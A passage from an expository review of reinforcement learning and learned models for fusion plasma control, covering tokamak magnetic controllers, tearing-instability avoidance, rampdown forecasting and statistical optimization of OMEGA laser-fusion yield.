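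The neutral-atom pulse was easier to explain than the pulses on IBM's machines because physicists had a simple, accurate model of the atoms, which in the ideal case follows only four quantum states. Baum and colleagues used reinforcement learning because they lacked such a model. They could still try the second simplification by fitting a smooth curve with a few adjustable numbers to a learned pulse, retuning those numbers on the machine and rerunning the benchmark. If the error stayed the same, the jumps between segments would be unnecessary, and the physicists would have a much simpler pulse to explain.

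## Tokamak magnets: controllers trained in a physics simulator

A bad controller can damage a fusion machine, unlike a bad pulse on a quantum computer, which spoils only one run. Physicists therefore can't let a reinforcement-learning program start from random actions on a fusion machine. Several groups have instead trained neural-network policies in simulators built from the equations of physics, then moved them to the real machine. Others train on models fitted to past experiments.

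### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel for fusion research. It holds a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their nuclei. Magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls. Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check* explains that contact with the walls would cool the plasma and damage the machine. One set of coils produces a field that runs around the ring. Another set, the poloidal field coils, controls the current through the plasma, its position and the shape of its cross-section. De Tommasi's *Plasma magnetic control in tokamak devices* describes magnetic control as one of the systems a tokamak needs from its first operation.

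Physicists like to stretch the cross-section vertically because an elongated plasma holds its heat better. But a strongly elongated plasma is unstable. If it drifts upward, the magnetic field pushes it further up, and the displacement grows as

z(t) = z₀ exp(γt),

where z₀ is the starting displacement and γ is the growth rate. On TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, one elongated plasma had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second. Without control, a displacement of 1 millimeter would become 10 centimeters in just over 3 milliseconds.

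A plasma that escapes control can collapse suddenly and put large forces on the vessel, which physicists call a disruption. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent runs of this Chinese machine ended in a disruption. Loss of vertical control caused 77 percent of these disruptions.

### What engineers can prove

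For small movements, engineers can describe the vertical motion with a linear equation,

dz/dt = γz + bu,

where u is the voltage on a stabilizing coil and b is the strength of its effect. A controller that sets u = −kz turns this into dz/dt = (γ − bk)z, so the displacement shrinks whenever bk is larger than γ. Engineers can also calculate how much delay this controller tolerates. If the voltage takes effect only after a time τ, no value of k works unless γτ is less than 1. At a growth rate of 1,400 per second, the sensors, computer and power supply together have about 0.7 milliseconds.

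Real designs use a matrix equation for the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma. One EXL-50U model has 386 variables. The calculation is larger but still tests whether any combination of disturbances would grow.

To build a conventional control system, engineers first calculate a schedule of coil currents for the planned plasma. They then add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current. These are usually PID controllers, which respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Another controller adjusts the plasma's shape. No sensor measures the shape directly, so a program reconstructs it from magnetic readings during the shot.

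The stability calculation applies only to plasmas close to the one for which the engineers simplified the equations. They therefore change the controller's settings as the plasma changes, and a new plasma shape can require a lot of design work.

A neural-network policy can replace most of these parts with one function from sensor readings to coil voltages. The one used on TCV has about 266,000 parameters. Engineers could approximate it with a linear controller near one operating point and repeat the stability calculation there, but that calculation would not cover large disturbances. Most of the evidence for such a policy therefore comes from testing it.

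### The first learned controller on TCV

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes trained policies that commanded all 19 of TCV's control coils 10,000 times a second. This was the first time reinforcement learning had run a tokamak's magnetic controls.

The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and vessel from circuit equations. It calculated the plasma's shape by balancing the plasma's pressure against the magnetic force on it. It used a few adjustable parameters for the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current distribution, and did not calculate how heat moves through the plasma. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

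To calculate the reward, the group converted the error in each controlled quantity into a score from 0 to 1, then combined the scores so that the worst ones counted most. A later version by Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, used

R = Σ wᵢxᵢ exp(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(αxᵢ),

where xᵢ is a score, wᵢ is its weight and α is negative. Suppose the plasma current scores 0.9 and the shape scores 0.3, with equal weights and α = −5. The plain average would be 0.6, but R is 0.33. Raising the shape's score to 0.4 increases R to 0.44.

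The formula can also lower the reward when control of one quantity improves. Raising the current's score from 0.9 to 1 lowers R slightly, to 0.32, because even more of the weight shifts to the shape. This may do little harm in practice, since Tracey and colleagues point out that better control of one quantity often helps with the others.

Degrave and colleagues did not know the exact resistance, pressure or current distribution of the plasma in a future shot, so they drew these values at random at the start of each simulated run, from ranges based on past experiments, and hid them from the policy. They also added sensor noise and random offsets in the power supplies. A policy that depended on one exact resistance would do badly in many of these runs, so training favored policies that used the sensor readings to correct errors. Reinschmidt and colleagues used a hidden laser offset for the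 same purpose in their atom trap. The method protects only against the kinds of variation included in the simulation.

The group also knew that the simulator was unreliable in some conditions, where an optimizer could find a high score that no real plasma would match. The group therefore gave these conditions a low reward or ended the simulated run with a large penalty. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero current when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. This was hard to simulate, so the group penalized currents near zero. The trained policy then used high voltages to cross zero quickly.

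Some of the learned behavior was easy to understand. When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, the policy made the plasma nearly round, which removes the vertical instability. The policy also drove the plasma current with an unexpected combination of coils, which put extra forces on the machine's structure. The reward had not accounted for these forces, so the group added a term to keep the currents in two of the coils similar.

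On TCV, a conventional controller formed each plasma and handed control to the policy at a preset time. The group did not train the policy further on the machine. In a basic test, the policy raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimeters and returned it to its starting condition. The group considered shape errors of up to 2 centimeters and current errors of up to 5 kiloamperes reasonable.

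| Plasma | Typical shape error (cm) | Typical current error (kA) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Strongly elongated | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| D-shaped cross-section facing the opposite way | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several places | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The policy also held two separate plasmas, or droplets, in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, which was new. Degrave and colleagues thought conventional methods could probably do this too, but with much more design work.

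The group calculated the shape errors after each shot from magnetic measurements, using the same force-balance equation as the simulator. A fault in the magnetic sensors could have caused errors in both the policy's control and the check. Camera images provide a more independent test. On TCV, they typically agree with the reconstructed boundary to about 1 centimeter, so they cannot confirm the smallest errors in the table, which are below that. The results show that the policies worked, but the group did not run a conventional controller on the same targets to compare accuracy.

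### When a better simulated score did not help

Tracey and colleagues improved the training in several ways. The original reward function gave the maximum reward for any shape error under 5 millimeters. A stricter version gave it only for a perfect match, which lowered the average simulated error in a simple task from 5.7 to 2.0 millimeters. Giving the policy its average past error in plasma current as an input greatly reduced a persistent offset in the current. For a longer task, the group split the simulated shot into three parts and trained on them in parallel with the full shot, which cut the training time from about 40 hours to 10.

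In the snowflake task, the target contains two X-points, places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma vanishes. Policies trained only with the stricter reward often failed to put the second X-point in place, because they got almost no reward until they came close. Training first with the looser reward and then with the stricter one reduced the X-point error by 57 percent in simulation.

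The group then tested three policies for the simple task on TCV, in one shot each.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Updated training | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Updated training with stricter reward | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. With one shot per policy, the difference could be chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the training range and that the third policy performed worse under those conditions. The error started small and grew during the shot, which fits this explanation. Either way, a better simulated score was no longer good evidence of a better controller.

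In the snowflake test on TCV, the X-point error fell from 3.66 to 1.74 centimeters, but the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. Before the disruption, its vertical oscillations grew and its boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points. The average error covers only the period before control failed, so it excludes the disruption.

### DIII-D without real-time reconstruction

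Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested learned policies on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The standard shape controller there relies on reconstructing the plasma boundary during the shot. The learned policy converted raw magnetic readings into commands for 18 coils every 0.25 milliseconds, without this step.

The group trained its policies in a simulator that included heat transport and a model of the power supplies. Each simulated run started with different temperatures, impurity levels and coil currents. On the real tokamak, the policies took over near the end of other research programs' shots, so a failure would do those programs little harm.

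In the first shot, DIII-D's separate fast controller for vertical position stayed on to help the policy. In the next, the group extended the policy's control from 0.5 to 3 seconds, longer than any training run, and switched off the fast controller partway through. Control did not get noticeably worse, but the plasma's outer edge had moved much closer to the wall than intended. The plasma was heated more than the one used in training, and the policy's coil currents were 15 percent too low in total.

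The training was probably part of the cause, because its simulated plasmas had no extra heating and cooled during every run, so the policy had little training on plasmas that stayed hot. For a second set of policies, Subbotin and colleagues took measured temperatures and densities, multiplied them by a random factor and kept them constant during each run. With these policies, changes in heating had no visible effect on the position of the plasma's center or X-point. The new policies also used different reference shots and fewer sensors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the simulated heating.

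In 11 shots with the same target, one of the new policies kept the average shape error mostly below 1.2 centimeters over the last 100 milliseconds. The X-point was typically about 0.4 centimeters off horizontally but 4 centimeters off vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the current near the plasma's edge, which they had not controlled in training. They did not compare the policy with the standard controller in matched shots.

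Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, later trained one policy to move the plasma between 120 shapes from past shots. In each training run they switched off about 30 percent of the magnetic sensors at random, so that the policy would tolerate broken ones. They also tested it in a second, independently written simulator, which gives some protection against a policy that exploits one simulator's errors. In the training simulator, the average error was 2.0 centimeters for a shape the policy had not seen, and over 5 centimeters for some extreme shapes. The policy also carried out two shape changes on the DIII-D tokamak.

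Sorokin and colleagues trained the network to output an estimate of the shape error along with the coil commands. Training without this extra output raised the average error from 4.0 to 4.8 centimeters. Physicists can also use the output to check whether the network has a reasonable estimate of the plasma's shape, but it doesn't show them how the network uses that estimate to choose a voltage.

### Vertical position on EXL-50U

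Xing and colleagues gave their policy a much narrower task. It took the plasma's vertical position as input and set the voltage of one set of coils, within ±180 volts. They compared it with a PID controller and with an LQR controller, which engineers calculate from a linear model to balance position errors against voltage. They also tried adding a correction for accumulated past error, which the PID controller already has, to the learned and LQR controllers.

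The researchers trained the policy and calculated the LQR controller on a model of one shot, then tested all the controllers on a model of another. The error score in the table is the position error added up over time, with later errors counting more.

| Controller | Error score (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.7 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.1 | 37.7 |
| LQR with correction | 9.2 | 36.8 |
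| Learned policy | 14.1 | 24.4 |
| Learned policy with correction | 3.1 | 30.3 |

The LQR controller came with a mathematical derivation but did worst, because the derivation used a model of the wrong shot. The simple correction removed most of its error. The PID baseline's accumulated-error setting was more than ten times slower than that of EXL-50U's own PID controller, so the table does not show how the policy compares with the controller the machine normally uses.

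The group also had to multiply the simulated position reading by 2.6 to match one real shot and by 2.3 to match another. With no scaling and no added noise, the simulated controller tended to lose control of the second plasma, although the real plasma had stayed under control.

The test on the machine was therefore more important. In more than ten shots, the policy took control for a preset period before the normal PID controller took over again. In seven shots, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under the PID controller with the first 100 under the policy. Both usually kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimeters of the target on average, and the policy used less voltage in all seven.

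The policy always ran second, so changes in the plasma over time could account for some of the difference. Running the policy first in half of the shots would control for this. The lower voltage is also unexplained, since the reward depended only on position. One possibility is that the PID controller responds more strongly to measurement noise because it acts on the error's rate of change.

In one shot, the policy stayed in control while the plasma current ramped down. The plasma then drifted from its target and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the changing plasma and the training model. The seven-shot comparison ends before this phase, so it shows only that the policy works while the current is nearly steady.

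### Errors in the measurements and the model

In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) studied such differences entirely in simulation. Every half second, their policy adjusts the plasma current, heating power and elongation of an ITER-sized plasma, but it does not command the coils directly. It aims for a chosen stored energy and safety factor. The safety factor measures how the magnetic field lines twist and helps determine whether the plasma is stable.

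The policy brought both the energy and the safety factor within 5 percent of their targets in 85 of 100 cases. In most of the failures, the current and heating power had reached their upper limits, and only the safety factor was off target. The reward helps explain this, because it penalizes an error of 200 megajoules in energy as much as an error of 2 in the safety factor. At targets of 400 megajoules and 3, a 5 percent error in energy is 10 percent of that 200 megajoules, while a 5 percent error in the safety factor is 7.5 percent of that 2. When the policy could not reach both targets, missing the safety factor therefore lowered the reward less than missing the energy by the same percentage.

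Choi and colleagues then added a constant error of up to 50 megajoules to the energy reading. The policy adjusted the heating and elongation until the false reading was back near its target of 270 megajoules, which shows that it responds to its measurements rather than following a fixed sequence. But when the reading was 50 megajoules too high, the plasma's true energy ended near 223 megajoules, 17 percent below the target. Any controller that relies on a single faulty sensor has this problem, and physicists would need another measurement to detect the error.

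The group also replaced the simulator's model of heat transport and changed the plasma's density, edge conditions and heating. Without retraining, the controller had a typical error of 5.3 percent in one altered simulator and 4.3 percent in another, compared with 3.2 percent in the original. The targets differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The group did not test another controller, and a well-tuned conventional one might have performed equally well. The simulations also left out the delays that a real machine would have in its current, heating and shape controls.

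### From simulation to a full shot

Physicists usually give a new controller more freedom in stages, because each stage can reveal faults that the previous one could not.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Instability and poor tracking in the modeled plasma | Errors in the simulator |
| Replay of recorded shots | Wrong signs, slow code and unreasonable commands | How the plasma would respond to the new commands |
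| Live shot with no power over the coils | Faults in the real data connections and timing | How the plasma would respond to the new commands |
| Short trial with a conventional controller before and after | The plasma's response under familiar conditions | Slow drifts and problems in other phases |
| Full shot after handover | Problems during large changes and shutdown | Rare failures |

A replay can't test stability because the recorded plasma moves the same way whatever the new controller does. It can still catch simple mistakes with little effort. For example, the wrong sign in the Quantum Moves code would have shown up as commands to turn the tweezer down when it needed more power.

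Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, followed a similar order on MAST Upgrade, a tokamak in England. They kept the machine's existing controller and used neural networks only to predict how each coil affects the plasma's shape. The control system uses these predictions to calculate virtual circuits, which are combinations of coil currents that change one feature of the shape without changing the others.

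In an invented example, adding 1 kiloampere to coil A moves the plasma's outer edge by 2 centimeters and its X-point by 1 centimeter. Adding the same current to coil B moves the edge by 1 centimeter and the X-point by 2 centimeters. To move the edge by 3 centimeters without moving the X-point, the controller adds 2 kiloamperes to A and subtracts 1 from B. Engineers can check this combination directly, even if they can't interpret the network that predicted the coils' effects. If both coils had nearly the same effects, the controller would need large, opposing currents to separate them, and small errors in the predicted effects would matter more.

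After simulations, the group tested the software on recorded shots. The software then ran during live shots, recording the commands it would have given while the conventional controller operated the coils. The group let it control the plasma only after these tests. In the first shot it controlled, it held the plasma in a familiar shape until the planned end.

The second shot added deliberate shape changes. The software followed them until a protection system for probes in the vessel ended the shot at 563 milliseconds. Amorisco and colleagues attribute this to a known operating problem, possibly a biased position estimate, because other attempts at the same shape that day had reached the same limit. In the third shot, they reduced the movement to avoid the probes. The plasma reached the requested shape, then touched part of the vessel's structure, and the controller lost the shape. The simulation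 before the shot had not predicted this, and the controller was not directly regulating the distance to that part.

In a fourth shot, the controller regulated all seven available features of the shape at once, and the shot reached its planned end, though less smoothly. The group did not try to show that the new method was better than the old one. Showing this would have needed many more shots.

### Limits that do not depend on the policy

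Training a policy to avoid excessive coil currents doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them in situations not covered in training. Hardware and separate protection software enforce the most important limits. On DIII-D, the policy's largest possible command corresponds to the power supply's full voltage, so it can't request more. On MAST Upgrade, the new software's requests pass through the existing protection system. *Praxist* (2026) describes a simulated control task modeled on MAST Upgrade, with fixed limits on the size and speed of each voltage change.

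These limits protect the coils, power supplies and probes, but they do not keep the plasma stable. In the linear equation for vertical motion, a voltage limit of U means that the coils can bring the plasma back only if

|z| < bU / γ.

Beyond that distance, the plasma keeps moving away even at full voltage. If the growth rate doubles, the distance halves.

Degrave and colleagues state that their policies are not guaranteed to prevent disruptions. For machines that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown system. A fallback controller uses the same coils and faces the same limit, so it has to take over before the plasma reaches the point of no return. If a policy fails when the plasma is halfway there, and the growth rate is 1,400 per second, the fallback has about half a millisecond to act, or five control steps on TCV.

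## Fusion experiments guided by models learned from past shots

Physicists could train magnetic controllers in a simulator because the equations for a plasma's position and shape are fairly accurate and quick to solve. Other plasma behavior is harder to simulate. Some instabilities need calculations far too slow for a controller that must act within milliseconds. At the end of a shot, when the current and heating fall together, physicists have no reliable equations for several important quantities. In laser fusion, fast simulations overestimate the energy released, and slower ones are generally not predictive either. In cases like these, physicists often fit a model to records of past shots and have an optimizer use it to search for a control strategy.

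### How an optimizer exploits a learned model

In an invented example, a plasma's true score at heating power P is 4P − P², but nobody knows this formula. Past shots at powers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 scored 1.75, 3 and 3.75. A fitted straight line, 0.83 + 2P, comes within 0.17 of all three. If the machine allows powers up to 3.5, an optimizer that searches this model will choose 3.5, where the line predicts 7.8. The true score there is 1.75, the same as the worst past shot.

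An optimizer searches for the highest prediction, so it tends to end up where the model's predictions are too high, a problem researchers call model exploitation. A small average error on past shots gives little protection, because the optimizer can choose settings those shots didn't cover. Repeating the calculation doesn't help either, because the model will return the same prediction every time.

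One safeguard is to fit several models and see where they disagree. Lines through each pair of the three past shots nearly agree at a power of 1, but predict scores of 6.75, 7.75 and 9.25 at a power of 3.5. This spread is a useful warning, but the true score is far outside it because all three models wrongly assume a straight line. Physicists can also keep the search close to past shots, or build known physics into the model to limit its errors.

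### Avoiding tearing instabilities on DIII-D

The magnetic field lines in a tokamak lie on nested surfaces. In a tearing instability, the lines on one surface break and reconnect into islands, and the plasma loses energy. Tearing instabilities are the leading cause of disruptions, especially under the conditions planned for ITER's standard operation, where the plasma rotates slowly and the vulnerable surface lies close to the wall. Under these conditions, the instability often causes a disruption before a controller can suppress it, so the controller has to prevent the instability from forming.

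Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network on past DIII-D shots to predict tearing instabilities. Its inputs are the plasma's temperature, density, rotation and other properties from center to edge, along with the planned heating and shape. It outputs the likelihood of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds later as a number from 0 to 1, which the group calls tearability. The group describes the network as a black box that can't identify the cause of an instability.

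They then used it to train a policy, with the reward

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where β is the normalized plasma pressure, T is the tearability and k is a chosen threshold. With k = 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2.3 earns 2.3 at a tearability of 0.45 but −0.05 at 0.55. The policy therefore learns to stay below the threshold first and raise the pressure second. It controlled the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the upper part of the plasma, which measures how D-shaped the cross-section is. DIII-D's existing control system converted these commands into coil currents and individual beam powers.

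Each training step started from a plasma measured in a real shot and looked only 25 milliseconds ahead, so prediction errors could not build up over a long simulated run. The reward still encourages the policy to exploit the predictor's errors, because the highest pressure usually lies just below the threshold. If the predictor underestimates the risk in some kinds of plasma, training will favor them. The group found that a 10 percent error in the measured density changes the tearability by about 20 percent on average, which is enough to matter for a policy that works this close to the threshold.

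| Control | Result on DIII-D |
|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure held at 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Conventional, pressure held at 1.7 | Stable |
| Learned, threshold 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
| Learned, threshold 0.5 | Stable until the planned end |
| Learned, threshold 0.7 | Stable until the planned end |

The policy with the most cautious threshold failed because its training did not include the minimum beam power that physicists had set to keep the plasma in a state that holds its heat well. The predictor gave about 300 milliseconds of warning, and the policy commanded less power, but the beams were already at the minimum. If the training had included this limit, the policy might have changed the plasma's shape instead, or avoided the situation earlier.

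Seo and colleagues report that all but one of the session's earlier shots disrupted, but only two did after the policy took over. The second of those two had lost control of its plasma current because of an unrelated fault. However, the earlier group includes shots in which tearing began before the policy was switched on, and all the controlled shots came later in the session, when the machine's condition may have changed. Conventional shots with pressure held at 2.0, alternated with controlled shots, would have been a better baseline than shots with pressure targets of 1.7 and 2.3.

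The group also compares its shot with an earlier experiment that adjusted only the beam power. The new shot did much better on a measure of fusion gain proportional to β/q², where q is the safety factor near the plasma's edge. Physicists had set q to about 3 in the new experiment, compared with 4 in the old one, which alone raises the measure by 78 percent. Tearing is harder to avoid at lower q, so the result is still an achievement, but the comparison doesn't isolate the policy's contribution.

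Seo and colleagues could partly explain the policy's actions. Higher pressure usually makes tearing more likely, so cutting the beam power is the obvious response to a warning. In some plasmas, however, the predictor gives a lower risk at higher power. The group attributes this to the fact that tearing has several causes, including the distribution of current in the plasma as well as its pressure. The policy can raise the power in such a plasma, whereas a rule that always cuts the power could make the plasma less stable.

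They also examined the policy's commands for 1,000 plasma states drawn from past shots. When the tearability was above 0.5, the commands lowered it in 98.6 percent of cases. When it was below 0.5, they raised the pressure in 90.7 percent. The policy had therefore learned the rewarded behavior. But the plasma responses in this check also came from the learned model, so it can't show whether a real plasma would respond the same way.

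Later DIII-D experiments used the opaque part of the system only for prediction. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which a network predicted tearing and the control system responded by driving current at the surface where the islands form. Physicists already knew that driving current there can suppress tearing, so they had to trust the network only for the timing. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) similarly combines a learned predictor with a control scheme based on physical intuition. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* also maps which parts of the temperature and other profiles raised or lowered the predicted risk. The map explains the network's prediction, but physicists would have to change those parts of the profiles in a real plasma to find out whether they cause tearing.

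### Controlling rotation with recorded data alone

A plasma usually rotates at different speeds from its center to its edge, and the differences affect its stability. Controllers on the DIII-D tokamak could regulate the average rotation, but not the whole profile. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues trained a policy to control the whole profile without a physics simulator, using only the records of about 18,000 past shots (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, 2026).

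The group fitted 25 neural networks to different samples of the records to guard against model exploitation. Each simulated training run used one network chosen at random, so a policy that relied on one network's error would fail in most other runs. The policy adjusted the power and torque (turning force) of the heating beams, the gas flow and the microwave heating.

Sonker and colleagues compared 13 training methods, and the method they chose had a tracking error about 19 percent lower than that of a network trained to imitate the commands in past shots. The test used the average prediction of the same 25 networks used to train the chosen policy. It could therefore detect a policy that exploited an error in one network, but not a policy that exploited an error all 25 shared, like the error shared by the three straight lines in the invented example.

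The policy controlled one reported shot on the machine. When the target rotation fell at 3 seconds, the policy slightly reduced the torque and sharply increased the gas flow, and the plasma slowed down. This made physical sense because new gas particles start out slow. But the group thought that the gas alone was too little to explain the slowdown, and that the torque had not stayed low for long. Their suggested explanation, which they did not test, was that a brief disturbance had moved the plasma into a slower state, where it remained.

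The rotation was also consistently off target, and it rose suddenly near the plasma's center after 4.5 seconds. The group looked for tearing and another common instability but found no clear evidence of either. The rotation later moved back toward the target, but the policy did not contribute to this change.

Sonker and colleagues attribute much of the difference between simulation and experiment to a mismatch in the measurements. The 25 networks had learned from smooth profiles that a program reconstructs after each shot, while the policy received noisier estimates during the shot. The group had tried training on the noisy estimates, but the networks learned poorly. Physicists could check this explanation without the tokamak by giving the policy both versions of the profiles from the same recorded shots and comparing its commands. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak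 Plasma Control* (2026) proposes fixing the mismatch with a converter that turns the reconstructed profiles into realistic live signals during training.

Another problem is that the records cover more than a decade, during which engineers upgraded DIII-D several times. The same commands can now produce a different plasma, so a model can fit the old shots well and still be wrong about the present machine.

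### Judging a model by the controller it produces

Researchers usually test a learned model by giving it the commands from past shots and measuring how well it forecasts the plasma. A new policy will send different commands, which may produce plasmas that the model forecasts badly. This happened on EXL-50U. A model followed a recorded shot closely for more than a thousand steps, and a policy trained in a learned model worked well in that model. But when the policy took over on the machine, the plasma drifted away from its target.

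Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, studied the problem using a physics simulator instead of the real EXL-50U. They generated four sets of 5,000 simulated runs. One set kept the plasma properties and target current fixed, one varied only the properties, one varied only the target, and one varied both. They fitted a model to each set, trained a policy in each model, and tested the policies in the original simulator under six conditions.

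| What varied in the training data | Forecast error | Test runs completed | Shortest test run, as a share of the planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.83 | 4 of 6 | 38% |
| Plasma properties | 0.71 | 5 of 6 | 94% |
| Target current | 0.65 | 5 of 6 | 68% |
| Both | 0.38 | 5 of 6 | 43% |

The model with by far the lowest forecast error did not produce the most reliable policy. Its policy lost control less than halfway through one test, while the policy from a model with almost twice the forecast error came close to finishing every run. The number of completed runs does not show this difference, so Shi and colleagues recommend also reporting how long each run lasted and how closely it followed the target.

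The ranking of the policies is much less certain. The group trained only one policy of this kind per model, and three of the four policies failed only once. All five failures occurred with the standard plasma properties and none in the 12 runs with altered properties, the opposite of what one would expect if unfamiliar plasmas were the main difficulty. Training several policies in each model would show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

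Shi and colleagues trained a second set of policies with random disturbances added to their commands. Such noise often makes a policy more robust, but these policies completed only 5 of 24 runs, compared with 19 of 24 for those trained without it. Sonker and colleagues had added noise to their policy's measurements and stopped increasing it when simulated performance began to fall. The amount and kind of noise evidently need testing too.

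The benchmark in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) uses a reference model learned from DIII-D shots both to generate training data and to test policies in place of the real tokamak. A policy that exploits errors in another model fitted to those data should do badly in the test. But the test would not reveal errors in the reference model, so a good score is weaker evidence about the real tokamak than a test on the machine would be.

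### Forecasts made before the shot

After a shot, physicists can usually find some version of a model that matches it. In a predict-first experiment, they commit to a forecast before the shot, so they can't adjust the model to fit the result. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the rampdown, the last phase of a shot, in which the control system reduces the plasma's current and energy.

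A rampdown is meant to end a shot safely, but it often pushes the plasma closer to several instabilities at once. Wang and colleagues had records of 311 rampdowns for training, only five of them, all incomplete, from the high-pressure plasmas they wanted to control. To learn from so few examples, they built known physics into the model. Its equation for the plasma's stored energy W has the form

dW/dt = −W/τ + heating − radiation,

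where τ is the time in which the plasma would lose most of its energy without heating. A standard kind of formula, with coefficients fitted to the data, gives τ, and a neural network can then multiply it by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Even for a very unusual plasma, the network can't make the predicted loss W/τ more than a third faster than the formula gives. This limits how much an optimizer can gain from the network's errors, though the formula may also be wrong.

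The group used reinforcement learning to find a schedule for the current, the beam power and the plasma's shape. They programmed the finished schedule into TCV's control system by hand, so they could inspect every command before the shot. The schedules were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a human expert with the same model might have found similar ones. In that case, most of the benefit came from the model.

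An early schedule ended in a disruption after the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan and the growth rate of the vertical instability rose about tenfold. The group then added random errors in this gap to the training. The new schedule kept the plasma larger and closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilize it. In a later shot with a similar error, the growth rate hardly changed. The new schedule was also less sensitive to such errors in a separate physics calculation, so the explanation doesn't depend on the learned model.

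For the main predict-first test, Wang and colleagues raised the starting current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes, which produced a combination of current and pressure for which they had no rampdown data. They published a range for each quantity because the simulated runs included uncertainty about the plasma and the controls. In one shot, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted ranges. In the other, they moved further outside because a heating beam failed and the plasma already had a tearing instability, neither of which the model included.

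Both shots ended without a disruption, so a safe ending does not prove that the forecast was right. The width of the forecast ranges also matters, because almost any result would fall within a very wide range. The first shot is good evidence that the model works modestly beyond its data. The second shows something the model leaves out, and the group might have explained away the mismatch if it had made the forecast after the shot.

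The learned schedules also seemed to improve on the earlier rampdowns. Two shots with the old schedule had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes with 4 kilojoules of stored energy, while the last five shots with learned schedules all ended at low current and energy. Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant reduction in the energy left at the end, but urged caution because they compared only nine experimental shots with five earlier ones, on a machine whose behavior drifts.

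### A formula that tripled laser-fusion yield

The OMEGA laser at the University of Rochester compresses small shells of frozen hydrogen fuel until some of the nuclei fuse. This method is called direct-drive fusion because the laser light strikes the shell itself. Physicists measure the yield by counting the neutrons released. They can adjust more than ten quantities that set the shape of the laser pulse and the dimensions of the shell. In *Tripled yield in direct-drive laser fusion through statistical modelling*, Gopalaswamy, Betti and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to search these designs and tripled the yield, setting a record for direct-drive fusion.

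The group kept using the inaccurate simulation. In the talk *Optimization of Direct-Drive Inertial Fusion Implosions Through Predictive Statistical Modeling*, Gopalaswamy (2018) explained why it could still be useful. If shots are repeatable, the measured yield depends only on the pulse and the target, and so do the simulation's outputs. As long as different designs give different simulated outputs, some formula must convert those outputs into the measured yield, even if the simulation leaves out important physics.

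One early version was

Y ∝ V^4.2 M^0.6,

where Y is the predicted yield, V is the simulated speed of the collapsing shell and M is the simulated mass at peak compression. A 10 percent increase in speed raises the predicted yield by about half. The simulation calculates the speed fairly well, which makes it a sensible starting point.

The physicists first tested the method on a problem whose answer they knew. They treated a detailed simulation as the experiment and a cruder one as the simulation, and found a formula that recovered the detailed results from the crude ones. They then used the formula to predict the yields of new OMEGA designs before firing the laser, and correctly predicted that larger targets would do better. The group then thinned the frozen fuel layer and adjusted the pulse, adding new results to the model as they went. The yield tripled in seven days of shots.

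These steps were mostly small, and a measurement followed each one. If a step had exploited an error in the formula, the next shot would have shown it. The group also forecast that the same design, scaled up to 1.9 megajoules of laser energy at the much larger National Ignition Facility, would release about 500 kilojoules. Shots on OMEGA can't check that forecast in this way. The calculation assumes even illumination from all sides and leaves out differences in how the laser light interacts with the plasma at the larger scale.

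Using the model raised the yield but did not show what limited it. Lees, Betti and colleagues (2021), in *Experimentally Inferred Fusion Yield Dependencies of OMEGA Inertial Confinement Fusion Implosions*, call it a "black box". They used 177 shots to build a new model in which each term represented a physical cause of lost yield, such as a misaligned laser, the age of the fuel or the size of the laser beams relative to the target.

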